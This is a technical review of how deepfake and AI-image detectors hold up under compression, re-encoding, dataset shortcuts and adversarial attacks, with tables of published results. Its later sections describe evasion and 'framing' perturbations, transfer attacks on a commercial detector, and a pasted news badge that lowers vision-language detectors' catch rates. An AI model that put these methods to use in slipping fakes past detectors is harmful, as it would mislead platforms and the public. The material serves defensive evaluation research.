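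Stronger agreement among the noisy copies increases the radius only a little. If all 100,000 agree, the reasoning used for the 300 clips gives a lower limit on p_A just short of 1 and a radius of about 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ is 0.5. A larger σ raises this maximum but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues correctly classified and certified 49% of images at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. The classifier used for radius 3 had σ = 1 and was right on only 44% of unaltered images, compared with 67% for the one used for radius 0.5.

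Certification is also slow. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds in 2019. At that speed, a platform with a million uploads a day would need nearly 1,300 processors to certify a single frame from each. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids the noisy copies by using a network whose output can never change by more than its input does. For a two-class detector of this kind, the gap between the score and the threshold is itself a certified radius. LipNeXt has one to two billion parameters, while most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million. On ImageNet, it improves the share of images correctly classified and certified at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier networks.

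*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes less demanding substitutes for full certificates. Their guarantees are marginal, meaning they hold on average over inputs rather than for each one. That average depends on which inputs arrive, so the guarantees may no longer hold if the inputs drift.

### Limits that a better proof would not remove

A detector of faint traces can be certified only up to a limited radius, whatever the method of proof. Suppose a fake frame differs from an otherwise identical real one only by a forensic trace of length s. A detector that tells them apart gives opposite verdicts to two frames s apart, so their certified radii cannot add up to more than s. If the trace changes every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by one grey level, s is 1.52. The detector therefore cannot be certified against all changes of length 3.04, because a change of half that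 length can remove the trace.

Even a better proof would not show that the verdict is correct, so an attacked frame can still have a valid certificate. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same verdict 75% of the time on every input. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 would certify all its verdicts to a radius of 0.34, including the wrong ones. They add that an attacker who sees the certificates learns where not to search, so operators should show them only to trusted people.

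Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only reliable, actionable information from a certification method is the absence of a certificate. That is fair for a platform that receives a file from a stranger, but a developer who tests on unaltered frames with known answers does learn from a certificate how much an attacker would have to change them.

### Certificates on corrupted images

Developers usually summarise certificates as an average over a test set, such as the 49% at radius 0.5. Like an ordinary error rate, that average comes from one distribution. In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) smoothed ImageNet classifiers with σ = 0.5 and calculated the average certified radius, counting a wrong verdict as zero, on clean images and on images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The table shows some of their results,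 including those for FourierMix, a training method that varies both coarse and fine patterns.

| Images | Average radius, trained with noise | Average radius, FourierMix with consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.600 | 0.750 |
| JPEG compression | 0.507 | 0.689 |
| Changed brightness | 0.419 | 0.544 |
| Defocus blur | 0.174 | 0.312 |
| Changed contrast | 0.027 | 0.069 |
| Fog | 0.013 | 0.039 |
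| Mean of all 15 corruptions | 0.256 | 0.397 |

Each certificate remains valid for the corrupted image it describes. But far fewer corrupted images than clean ones get a correct verdict with a useful radius, so the average on clean images overstates the protection in deployment. Sun and colleagues trace the weakness to training on Gaussian noise, which prepares a network for fine-grained changes but not broad ones. They argue that the foggy and low-contrast images are not simply too hard, because other robust networks, without certificates, stayed accurate on a similar set of CIFAR-10 images.

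JPEG compression did little damage to these classifiers, which name the main object in a photograph. This result offers little reassurance for video platforms whose detectors rely on forensic traces, because compression can erase those traces and still leave a dog visible.

FourierMix with consistency training, which trains a network to give the same answer on altered versions of an image, raised the average radius in every row. Consistency training without FourierMix did almost as well, averaging 0.395 over the 15 corruptions. With both methods, the radius in fog remained far below the radius on clean images. On CIFAR-10, two methods that adapt a network using 500 unlabelled corrupted images slightly lowered the average radius, from 0.363 to 0.356 and 0.357.

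A classifier that relies on a shortcut loses even more accuracy and certified robustness when the data change. In *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness*, Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2024) trained one to sort handwritten digits into low and high, with colour closely tied to the label. When they reversed the link between colour and label, its accuracy was 21% and its average certified radius 0.07, compared with 72% and 0.37 on digits without colour. A fake-video detector that has learned file history instead of signs of forgery would face the same reversal. The paper's method extracts the causes of the label, here the digit's shape, and applies smoothing to those. The guarantee then assumes that the link between cause and label is the same everywhere, and its benefit depends on whether training found the right causes.

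### Certificates for a whole shifted distribution

Kumar and colleagues certify the accuracy of a classifier on the whole distribution instead of the verdict on each image. The classifier applies one random transformation to each image before judging it. If the images then shift by an average of at most ε, its accuracy falls by no more than

2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1,

where σ is the spread of the random transformations. Because only the average counts, the guarantee holds even if some images change a lot and others not at all. It needs just one random copy per image in service, and calculating the certificate for a whole distribution took about 25 seconds.

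When changes are measured in pixel values, the formula is no more useful for re-encoding than an ordinary certificate. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 3.04, it allows accuracy to fall by 99.8 percentage points. The formula becomes useful when the distance measure suits the type of change. For colour shifts, Kumar and colleagues use the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which each colour's strength changes. If a new camera boosts red by 10%, ε is log₂1.1, or 0.14, and with σ = 0.5 accuracy can fall by at most 11 percentage points. Measured in pixel values, the same boost may move a 224 by 224 image by about 9, far outside the radii that smoothing can certify.

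The method works for colour because two shifts in a row equal one larger shift. Compression doesn't combine this way, because encoding a clip twice is not the same as encoding it once at a stronger setting. Kumar and colleagues also say that distances fixed in advance may not suit more complicated changes, such as weather. When fakes are rare, a bound on overall accuracy is of little use to an operator, who would need to calculate one for fakes alone.

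### Three ways to make the promise hold

A certifier can state the range of conditions that a certificate covers instead of predicting the change. *TSS* (2020) certified 63.6% of CIFAR-10 images against every rotation within 30 degrees, and was the first to certify against Gaussian blur and changes in brightness. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) covers gamma correction, a common tone curve, and includes the rounding errors that limited colour depth causes. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) certifies a detector against metamorphic attacks, in which malware changes the form of its own code.

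This kind of certificate covers every setting in its stated range, including untested ones. But the changes that matter most for detectors are often the hardest to include in that range. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, found that rotating an image twice does not give exactly the same result as rotating it once by the combined angle, because of rounding and interpolation, so they had to bound the error separately. *GSmooth* (2022) certified fewer images against pixelation and most kinds of blur than against simpler transformations.

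For a codec, exhaustive testing may be more practical than proof. The x264 encoder has only 52 whole-number quality settings, so a developer can run every test clip through all of them. The result is exact for those clips and that encoder version, and an estimate for everything else. With either approach, someone must check that inputs stay within the stated range once the detector is in use.

Another reply is to freeze the processing chain. The operator keeps the camera, its software, the codec and the decoder the same, and repeats the test before changing any of them. This prevents most acquisition shift, and in a hospital or factory it may keep a test result valid for a long time. A video platform can freeze only the part of the chain it owns, because users' phones and apps process the clips before upload. Freezing also doesn't protect against new kinds of patient, new video generators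 or deliberate attacks, and it can delay security updates.

The operator can instead normalise the inputs, for example by converting every clip to the same size and compression before it reaches the detector. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) gives some support for this. The smallest perturbations tested cut an image classifier's accuracy from 58% to 23%, and compressing the attacked images raised it to 48%. But an attacker who knows about the compression can choose changes that survive it, and the formula of Fawzi and colleagues suggests that these need not be very large.

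Normalising also cannot restore detail that an earlier codec removed, so the operator can make all clips comparable only by reducing the better ones to the quality of the worst. For the invented detector, that would mean permanently accepting something like Case B, where error rates stay much the same when users change codecs but the detector misses most fakes.

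## Experiments with compression and re-encoding

Researchers can measure how a codec affects a detector by scoring a set of clips, compressing the same clips and scoring them again. Any change in the scores comes from the compression. In 2026, several groups ran this kind of test on real detectors, and the results ranged from no visible effect to complete failure.

### Missed fakes after repeated re-encoding

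People often save a video from one platform and post it on another, and each platform compresses it again. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that imitates this. It has 10,000 clips, about 70% of them fake. Three recent generators made some of the fakes from a caption and the first frame of a real clip. Editing tools made the rest by replacing a person, changing the lighting or extending the footage. About half of the source videos show subjects such as crime, disasters and war.

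The researchers measured how six platforms compress actual uploads and copied the settings. For Instagram and TikTok they used H.265, the successor to H.264, at CRF 10 and 20. For WhatsApp, WeChat, RedNote and X they used H.264 at CRF 22 to 24. They then put every clip through a mixed chain of these settings: 40% of the clips once, 30% five times, 20% ten times and 10% twenty times. They also gave real and fake clips matching lengths and frame rates and stripped the metadata, so that detectors could not use these properties to tell them apart.

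None of the 18 detectors caught more than 15% of the fakes at a 1% false-positive rate. WaveRep, which looks for forensic traces in fairly fine detail, did best with 14.1%. Skyra-RL, a vision-language model that takes in pictures and text and answers in words, caught 11.4%, and no other detector reached 5%. D3, which measures how a network's description of the frames changes over time, had the highest AUC at 0.69, but it caught only 1.3% of the fakes at that false-positive rate, hardly more than random scores would. On 22 of the clips, 225 volunteers were right 55% of the time, the same as if they had called every clip fake.

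A detector can score badly on a new benchmark because it never worked as the researchers ran it, because the generators and scenes are unfamiliar, or because compression removed the evidence it relies on. To separate these causes, Liu and colleagues tested four detectors on an existing benchmark called AIGVDBench, on their own clips before platform compression, and on the same clips after up to 30 re-encodes. A good score on AIGVDBench shows that the detector works. A drop between AIGVDBench and the new clips before compression comes from new generators and content, and a further drop on the re-encoded clips can only come from re-encoding.

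| Detector | AUC on AIGVDBench | AUC on new clips before platform compression | AUC on the same clips after 5 or more re-encodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep | 0.98 | 0.93 | about 0.5 |
| Skyra-RL | 0.74 | 0.63 | about 0.57 |
| D3 | about 0.69 | about 0.69 | about 0.69 |

WaveRep still worked on the new generators, but after re-encoding it could barely distinguish real clips from fakes. If its scores for real and fake clips follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.93 means catching about 41% of fakes at a 1% false-positive rate, and an AUC of 0.5 means catching 1%. This is Case B, which changing the threshold cannot fix. Skyra-RL's performance dropped more on the new clips than under compression. Re-encoding lowered the AUC of the fourth detector, GenD, which judges each frame separately using a large pretrained network, by 0.08. The scores of all four detectors stayed flat beyond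 five re-encodes.

Repeated re-encoding removed the evidence WaveRep relied on in generated frames. Before compression, a generated frame had faint edges scattered over smooth areas such as sky and smoke. After 20 re-encodes, these edges were gone, leaving the outline of the main object and a pattern of codec blocks, both of which also appeared in the matching real frame. WaveRep's training steers it towards medium to fine diagonal patterns, which survive one round of compression better than horizontal and vertical ones but still fade after several rounds.

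Cakiroglu and colleagues found much less damage from a single re-encode. They trained a linear classifier on WaveRep's frame scores, and its AUC fell only from 0.995 to 0.971 after they re-encoded every clip once at CRF 23, reduced it to 8 frames per second and resized it. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because they used different generators and Cakiroglu and colleagues refitted their classifier to the re-encoded clips, but the number of re-encodes probably explains much of the difference.

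That number is also the least realistic part of the benchmark. Liu and colleagues measured the platforms' settings but chose the chain lengths themselves, and 60% of their clips went through at least five re-encodes. The damage should be smaller on a platform that mostly receives first uploads, but it could be as large on one that mostly receives reposts.

### Smaller frames, fewer frames and a news badge

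Sharing a video changes more than its codec. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 150 real clips of crises and had nine generators make a fake from the first frame of each. They then processed the real clips and fakes identically, converting them from the VP9 codec to H.264, halving their width and height, cutting the frame rate to 8 frames per second and adding an invented news badge.

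Skyra and BusterX++ are existing vision-language models fine-tuned to detect fake video. Tested in five configurations, they caught an average of 46.0% of the fakes before any changes and 29.9% after a change of codec alone. Also halving the frame size reduced this to 7.9%. After all four steps, the models caught 1.4%.

The models mainly shifted toward labelling clips "real", rather than making more errors of both kinds. The balanced accuracy reported by Liang and colleagues, which is the average of the true-positive rate and specificity, implies that the share of real clips flagged as fake also fell, from 27% at the start to 21% after the change of codec and 7% after all four steps. By then the models were flagging real clips more often than fakes, so a flag was no longer evidence that a clip was fake.

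The badge is an odd case because it leaves the scene unchanged. Adding it after the codec change cut the share of fakes caught from 29.9% to 14.0% and the share of real clips flagged from 21% to 12%. A model that processes the whole frame may have learned that news footage is usually real, and anyone can paste a badge onto a fake.

Liang and colleagues also tested seven detectors of more traditional design, but their results reveal little about the effect of sharing because the detectors were already near chance on the original clips. Their mean AUC was 0.51 on those clips, 0.49 after the change of codec and 0.47 after all four steps. The same detectors had reached between 0.68 and 0.99 on public reference benchmarks, so new generators and new content had lowered their performance before any re-encoding. ForgeLens fell from 0.62 to 0.36, while DeCoF rose from 0.60 to 0.62. The ranking of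 the seven on the original clips had almost no relation to their ranking after all four steps.

Both experiments tested Skyra, but they measured different things. Liu and colleagues ranked clips by how strongly the model's output favoured "fake", and up to 30 re-encodes lowered Skyra-RL's AUC by only 0.06. Liang and colleagues counted final verdicts, and a single change of codec cut the average catch rate by a third. Both results are possible if compression pushes most answers towards "real", because many verdicts would then change while the ranking might not. An operator could recover some of the missed fakes by moving the threshold, but with an AUC near 0.6, recovering many would cause a large number of false alarms.

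### False alarms from a change of frame rate

Re-processing can also make detectors flag real clips as fake. Cakiroglu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of ReStraV, a detector that measures how straight a path a clip's frames trace through a neural network's feature space. They set the threshold so that it flagged 5% of the real clips in AIGVDBench. Re-encoding the clips with H.264 at the original frame rate left the false-positive rate at 5%, but also resampling them to 8 frames per second raised it to 72%. On resampled real clips from five other collections, the rate was 57% to 72%.

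The cause is ReStraV's frame sampling, which takes 24 frames from a two-second window. A clip at 8 frames per second has only 16 frames in that window, so the sampler repeats some of them. The same happens with any clip shorter than two seconds. In AIGVDBench, a typical fake has 33 frames at 24 per second and lasts about 1.4 seconds, while the real clips are several times longer. Repeated frames therefore occur mostly among the fakes, and a classifier trained on these clips can learn that repetition means "fake". At 8 frames per second, every real clip has repeated frames too.

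GenVidBench, another benchmark, has a similar flaw. Four of the five generators that Cakiroglu and colleagues could use in this comparison produce 8 to 10 frames per second, while the real clips run at 30. ReStraV's features reached an AUC of 0.85 on the clips as published. When the researchers converted every clip to the same codec settings, frame size and frame rate (8 per second) and retrained the classifier, the AUC fell to 0.60. The same features distinguish two collections of real videos about equally well (0.59).

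Cakiroglu and colleagues also measured how many more fakes a detector misses when its threshold is recalibrated for a new benchmark, where the content and generators differ as well as the processing. They chose a new threshold on half of the new benchmark's real clips and tested it on the other half. The false-positive rate returned to between 4.1% and 6.8% for every detector, but the increase in missed fakes varied widely.

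| Features used by the classifier | False positives at old threshold | Fakes caught at old threshold | Fakes caught after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion vectors stored by the codec | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| General appearance (CLIP) | 9% | 40% | 35% |
| ReStraV | 9% | 39% | 22% |
| WaveRep frame scores | 5% | 95% | 93% |
| WaveRep internal features | 8% | 99% | 99% |

WaveRep lost almost no performance because its scores still separated real clips from fakes. For the motion vectors, the old threshold had caught many fakes only because it flagged many clips, both real and fake.

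The researchers did not measure how many fakes a detector would miss if it were recalibrated after the frame-rate change alone, but a rough estimate is possible. With all clips at 8 frames per second, the retrained ReStraV classifier had an AUC of 0.60 on GenVidBench and 0.78 on AIGVDBench. If the scores for real and fake clips are normally distributed with equal variance, it would catch about 10% of fakes on GenVidBench and 30% on AIGVDBench at a 5% false-positive rate. These figures are for the researchers' linear classifiers, and the detectors as released may flag different clips.

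Changing the codec can also remove false alarms. One of the collections stores its real clips in MPEG-4 Part 2, an older format than H.264. The classifier that uses WaveRep's frame scores flagged 24% to 27% of these clips as fake in their published form, but at most 6% after a plain H.264 re-encode. Converting old files to H.264 before running such a detector would help, provided the conversion doesn't also erase the traces that reveal old fakes.

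Detectors can mistake real clips for fakes even when the clips come straight from the camera. Liu and colleagues included real footage with common faults in their tests, such as unstable autofocus or heavy sensor noise in the dark. At its released threshold, D3's false-positive rate was 39 percentage points higher on these clips than on ordinary real ones.

### Shortcuts learned from files and sources

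ReStraV's repeated frames are an example of a shortcut, a pattern that separates the classes in a collection but has nothing to do with the task. Cakiroglu and colleagues looked for the simplest possible shortcut. They trained a classifier on only the numbers of I-, P- and B-frames declared in each file, without examining the picture. It separated real clips from fakes with an AUC of 0.999 on GenVidBench, 0.997 on AIGVDBench, and 0.84 and 0.89 on two others. The real clips in GenVidBench typically have 250 frames and the fakes 16.

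To remove this shortcut, the researchers first re-encoded every clip with the same settings and compared stretches of equal length. The AUC fell to chance on GenVidBench but stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 on the other three benchmarks, because the encoder chooses frame types according to what happens in the clip. It reached exactly 0.5 on all four only after they imposed a fixed pattern of frame types and dropped clips shorter than two seconds. A high score on these benchmarks, as published, is therefore weak evidence that a detector recognises fakes, although the leak does not prove that any particular detector exploits it.

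Skyra's standard prompt labels each frame with its time in the clip. Liang and colleagues replaced these times with plain frame numbers, without changing the images. They tested Skyra's two versions on 633 fakes that all five human reviewers had judged real, along with the matching real clips. Balanced accuracy fell from 72.0% and 74.5% to 53.7% for both versions. Guessing gives 50%, so most of their accuracy above chance depended on the timestamps.

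An explanation of what a detector measures can also be convincing but wrong. Blood flow causes tiny, regular colour changes in a person's face, and some developers have built detectors on the idea that a synthetic face has no pulse. Harraq (2026), in *Pulse or Provenance?*, tested that idea on faces that software had animated from a single photograph. A simple trace of colour over time separated them from real videos with an AUC of 0.998. But the trace worked just as well when it came from the background, and it worked better at frequencies above the range of a human heartbeat than within it. Adding an artificial pulse to the fakes' traces only raised the share that passed as real from 2.0% to 2.5%.

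The trace does partly reflect the generation process. Harraq took real videos and used two programs to recreate each one from its first frame. The recreated clips differed from the originals in the same way as the fakes did, with AUCs from 0.77 to 0.93. When one program instead rebuilt every frame from itself, the AUC was only 0.58. So animating a still image leaves a flicker in the colours. The detectors still depended heavily on where a video came from. Those trained on faces in one collection classified more than 99% of the real videos in another as fake.

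If a certifier tests a detector on a collection with such a shortcut, the detector may have been poor at its real task from the start, and this will become apparent on the first platform that re-encodes uploads.

### Why detectors that read content hold up better

Older experiments on object detectors found that compression did much less harm. O'Byrne, Sugrue and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems*, compressed 50 surveillance videos with H.264 at five settings, then ran YOLOv5, a popular network of the time, to find people, bikes and vehicles. They scored it by F1, which combines recall and precision into one number between 0 and 1. F1 was 0.89 at both CRF 22 and CRF 37, although CRF 37 used only about a seventh of the data. It fell to 0.84 at CRF 42 and 0.76 at CRF 47.

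Berger (2021), in *A Structured Analysis of the Video Degradation Effects*, found that compression can improve detection. He compressed 1,026 street photographs from a car's camera, each showing one pedestrian, with four encoders at 52 quality settings each. An earlier version of YOLO detected 68.8% of the pedestrians in the original pictures. At the best setting, it detected 72.2% after H.264, 72.1% after H.265, 72.4% after a hardware version of H.265 and 73.6% after AV1, a newer codec. O'Byrne and colleagues saw a slight gain at CRF 32 and suggest that compression removes noise along with detail.

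Berger's reported gains are probably smaller than they look. He picked the best of 52 settings using the same pictures he used to report the result, and some setting will usually come out ahead by luck. He also warns that the best setting may change with the content and lighting, so an operator can't count on the gain. The lossiest settings reduced performance significantly.

The codec's rounding explains most of the contrast with WaveRep. It removes the weak, fine patterns of a forensic trace but barely changes the strong, coarse ones that a person in the middle of a frame produces. The object detectors' failures fit this account. In the surveillance videos, detection declined most for bikes, which have thin frames. The detectors lost small objects before large ones, and they did worst in dark scenes and on fast-moving targets. An object detector starts to fail when compression removes the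 object's shape, and by then a person can see the damage.

Baid, James and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, offer a further reason why compression may have little effect on vision-language models. These models shrink each frame and cut it into patches before processing it, and they rely more on overall shape than on fine texture, so much of what the codec discards would have had little influence anyway. The company behind the paper compared ordinary H.265 video with H.265 video that its own product had simplified first, both at CRF 28, and found no loss in the quality of the models' descriptions. Because both versions used H.265, the experiment doesn't test this explanation directly and cannot show how much H.265 itself affects the descriptions.

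Tests of fake-video detectors provide more recent evidence for the general pattern. In Liu and colleagues' compression chains, which mix H.264 and H.265, WaveRep's performance fell far more than that of Skyra-RL or D3, but the chains do not separate the two codecs' effects. The YOLO results are too old to use for certifying a current pedestrian detector, although the reasoning about strong and weak patterns should still apply.

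D3 and Skyra-RL withstood compression, but they had less performance to lose, since neither came close to WaveRep on clean clips. Detectors that read a clip's content also do worse on some subjects. At their released thresholds, Skyra-RL and another vision-language model, Ivy-xDetector, caught 13 and 14 percentage points fewer fakes when the clip showed security-camera footage, war, crime or disaster, which are the fakes a platform would most want to catch. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality and chaotic motion of such scenes, which are also found in real footage of them. Developers of fake-video detectors currently have to choose between strong evidence that compression destroys and weak evidence that survives it, or try to combine them.

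### The same problem in sound

The choice of codec can determine which kind of error an audio detector makes. In *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) compressed real and synthetic speech with neural-network codecs. They measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of real recordings it flags as fake. At 0.5 kilobits per second, the DAC codec raised one detector's equal error rate to 63.5%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

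One experiment compressed only the real speech or only the fakes, to find out which of the two compression was affecting. With the DAC codec, compressed real speech became hard to tell from untouched fakes, while compressed fakes remained easy to tell from untouched real speech, so DAC was making real speech look fake. Another codec, X-Codec, mainly did the opposite, hiding the signs of forgery in fake speech.

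The researchers then changed the codec instead of the detector. They added trainable parts to DAC, about 1.75% of its size, and trained them to preserve the evidence that one detector needed. At the same bitrate, that detector's equal error rate fell from 63.5% to 13.7%. The rates of two detectors not used in the training also fell, from 45.9% to 14.8% and from 25.7% to 13.2%. A platform that controls its own codec can use this remedy.

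### How far training on degraded inputs helps

Training on compressed examples, the obvious response to compression, did little for YOLOv5. O'Byrne and colleagues added 22,571 images with realistic compression damage to the training data, and F1 on heavily compressed footage rose by at most 1%. Harraq's colour-flicker detector gained more. Its AUC fell from 0.998 to 0.857 on clips at CRF 40, and retraining at that quality raised it to 0.931, recovering about half of the loss. Retraining teaches a detector to use the evidence that remains after compression. Some of the flicker remained, but compression had often erased the missing objects from the surveillance footage.

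A harder test is whether training on some kinds of damage protects against others. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with 337 participants that tested this on pictures of faces. The organisers supplied 1,000 training images with noise, blur, JPEG compression, resizing and colour changes, and let teams add any public data. The public test set included kinds of damage that the supplied images did not, such as scattered black and white pixels and a faint enlarged copy of the picture laid over itself. Teams had 24 hours to submit answers. The organisers then ran the best entries on a private set with two further kinds of damage and another method of forgery.

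The winning team's detector had an AUC of 0.922 on the public set and 0.917 on the private one, so the unfamiliar damage barely affected it. Other teams' scores dropped more. The team with the best public score fell from 0.923 to 0.869, and the seventh-placed team fell from 0.842 to 0.762. The leading entries used large pretrained networks, usually several combined, and trained them on heavily damaged data. One team applied 18 kinds of random damage, including repeated JPEG compression and simulated H.264 transmission losses, to a pool of about 377,000 frames.

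This is the best evidence that broad training can carry over to new kinds of damage, but it has limits. The competition did not compare the same detector with and without such training, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from training on damaged images and how much from the large networks. It used still images of altered faces, not video. It also scored detectors only by AUC, which does not account for the difficulty of setting a threshold on unfamiliar inputs. Even with the threshold set at exactly a 1% false-positive rate, a detector with an AUC of 0.917 would catch only about 36% of fakes, assuming that scores for real and fake images are normally distributed with equal variance.

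Changing what a detector learns may help as much as changing its training images. *Learning Continuous Source Responses for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) introduces CuRe, a method that blends a real and a generated image in random proportions and trains a network to estimate the generated share, rather than to label images real or fake. It then keeps 128 of the network's 1,024 feature directions for a simple classifier to use, choosing those that respond to the change from real to generated but not to blending or content as such. CuRe compresses the generated training images as JPEGs at quality 96 to match the real ones, which keeps the network from using the difference in format as a shortcut, but the training includes no heavily compressed images.

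The paper tested CuRe and four earlier methods on fakes from 20 sources at progressively lower JPEG quality, without retraining them or changing their thresholds. The figures are balanced accuracy in percent.

| Method | Quality 100 | Quality 70 | Quality 50 | Quality 30 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 74.7 | 73.2 | 70.6 | 64.8 | 9.9 |
| DRCT | 73.4 | 71.1 | 67.7 | 64.7 | 8.7 |
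| DDA | 85.0 | 77.2 | 74.2 | 70.5 | 14.5 |
| GAPL | 91.3 | 85.8 | 81.9 | 74.7 | 16.6 |
| CuRe | 92.8 | 92.7 | 91.7 | 90.4 | 2.4 |

GAPL and CuRe score almost the same at quality 100, so certification based on clean images would give them similar ratings, but they are nearly 16 points apart at quality 30.

The table does not show why CuRe is robust. CuRe uses a different pretrained network from the older methods, and three of those methods came with their own training data. On the same network, balanced accuracy on clean images was 80.2% with ordinary real-or-fake training and 92.6% with CuRe's training. The paper also reports that ordinary training made the network's features separate images by JPEG quality, while CuRe's training mixed the qualities together. This suggests that CuRe's training task discourages the network from relying on image format. The paper does not include a JPEG test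 of the ordinarily trained version, so it is unclear how much of CuRe's robustness comes from the training task.

A single JPEG compression also damages a picture less than repeated sharing does. On RealChain, a collection that includes images damaged in several ways in succession, CuRe's balanced accuracy was 79.7%, the lowest of its ten benchmark results but still 12 points above the next-best method.

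## Experiments with deliberate perturbations

Unlike a codec, an attacker fits each change to the detector, and how well this works depends on what they know and how much they can change. A threat model states both. Tests of fake-media detectors mostly use three:

- **The attacker knows the detector.** They have a copy of the network and can calculate how each pixel value affects the score.
- **The attacker can only query it.** They submit inputs and get back a score or a verdict.
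- **The attacker prepares on a substitute.** They work on a different detector and rely on the two making similar mistakes.

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial perturbations of image classifiers in 2013. Attacks on fake-image detectors followed around 2020, when Carlini and Farid used a substitute model to cut a detector's AUC from 0.95 to 0.22 (recounted in Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026, *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*). By 2026, researchers had extended the tests to video, a commercial service and files that a platform compresses after the attack, and most detectors still fail these tests.

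### When the attacker knows the detector

In *CivicBench*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of fake political video against an attacker with full knowledge of the detectors. They used 10,800 clips of invented politicians from eight generators and 2,632 real clips of speeches, briefings, legislatures and protests. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the real clips, then let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 1, 2 or 4 brightness levels out of 255. The attacks aimed either to hide a fake (evasion) or to make a detector flag real footage (framing), which would help someone who wants to dismiss an authentic recording.

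A perturbation of one brightness level defeated four of the six published detectors that had no special protection. These four missed every attacked fake and flagged at least 98% of the attacked real clips as fake. Before the attack, they caught only 1% to 36% of the fakes, so framing real clips as fake did more damage than hiding fakes. An operator who assumes that attackers only hide fakes would not test for framing.

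The other two detectors read the motion vectors that a codec stores. Tiny changes can alter many of these vectors because, when the codec searches for a match for each block, the best match typically beats the second best by only 0.15 to 0.34 brightness levels. After changes of one level, these two detectors caught 2% and 5% of the fakes and flagged 77% and 35% of the real clips. Such detectors can look more robust than they are because the codec's search prevents an attacker from calculating directly how a pixel affects the score.

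Cakiroglu and colleagues explain the failures by comparing a clip's margin (how far its score is from the threshold) with the attack's reach (the furthest it can move the score). The verdict changes when the reach exceeds the margin. For detectors built on one attack-resistant network, the reach grew almost in proportion to the allowed change, so they could use an attack at one level to predict, to within 11 percentage points, the share of verdicts that would change at four levels.

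Detectors without a trained classifier are no safer. Many image generators contain an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then restores it. The autoencoder usually restores its own generator's images more accurately than photographs, so a detector can flag any image with a small restoration error. Demchenko and colleagues tested three such detectors on 300 generated images and 100 photographs. Altering the generated images by 3 or 4 brightness levels increased their restoration errors, and the AUC generally fell to 0.5 or below. The attacker knows which generator made the images, and many autoencoders are public, so the attack requires no information from the detector's developer.

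RDD, the newest of the three detectors, has a second component that became better at recognising fakes as the perturbation grew, because the altered images no longer resembled the generator's usual output. Including this component made the attack less effective. But the attack targeted only the restoration error, so the result does not show how well the component would resist an attack that targeted both.

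*Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of three reconstruction-based detectors, with 10,000 images for each of four generators. Changes of up to 8 levels brought accuracy close to 0%, so the detectors called nearly every fake real and nearly every photograph fake. The paper attributes this failure to restoration errors that are too faint to withstand a perturbation. This agrees with the limit on robustness certificates for detectors of faint traces.

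### Attacks without a copy of the detector

Keeping a detector's network secret does not prevent these attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) tested four detectors on 1,500 real and generated images, changing pixel values by up to 8 levels. They attacked each detector with perturbations computed on the other three. The strongest attack cut the average AUC from 0.875 to 0.02 or less, which means the detectors almost always rated a generated image as less likely to be fake than a real one.

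A single substitute worked well only if it resembled the target detector. UnivFD, a detector built on the pretrained network CLIP, fell from an AUC of 0.91 to 0.18 when the substitute also used CLIP. With substitutes of a different design, its AUC stayed near 0.8.

Mavali and colleagues also tried the attack on HIVE, a commercial detection service whose design is not public. On 200 images, HIVE's AUC fell from 0.989 to 0.766. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 99% of the fakes before the attack and 30% after. The company confirmed the findings. The sample is small, but the researchers prepared the attack entirely on academic detectors, without access to HIVE's network.

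Du, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *TIGA*, studied an attacker who has substitute models and can also query the target detector. Their attack influences an image while the generator is producing it, rather than altering it afterward. They trained four detectors on fake faces from one generator, and all four exceeded 95% accuracy. Against each detector, the attack succeeded on every fake that the detector had previously caught.

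They also ran the attacked images through five detectors that had not been used in the attack. Two of these passed 78% and 91% of the unaltered fakes as real, so their results are weak evidence of the attack's effect. The other three passed between 4% and 22% of the unaltered fakes and between 22% and 86% of the attacked ones. All the images were faces from a single generator, so the rates may differ for other subjects.

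### Does compression wash a perturbation out?

Compression removes some perturbations, but not reliably enough to serve as a defence. Demchenko and colleagues found that saving attacked images as JPEGs at quality 90 slightly improved detection. At lower qualities, compression harmed the detectors more than it helped them.

Du and colleagues measured this over a wider range. The table shows the percentage of attacked fakes that one of their detectors, a ResNet-50 network, classified as real after JPEG compression. SimBA, PGD and Square are earlier attacks that add a pattern to a finished picture.

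| Attack | Kind of change | Quality 95 | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 30 | Quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | Sparse, faint | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 86 |
| PGD | Fine noise | 27 | 29 | 31 | 29 | 88 |
| Square | Coarse coloured patches | 82 | 88 | 87 | 70 | 93 |
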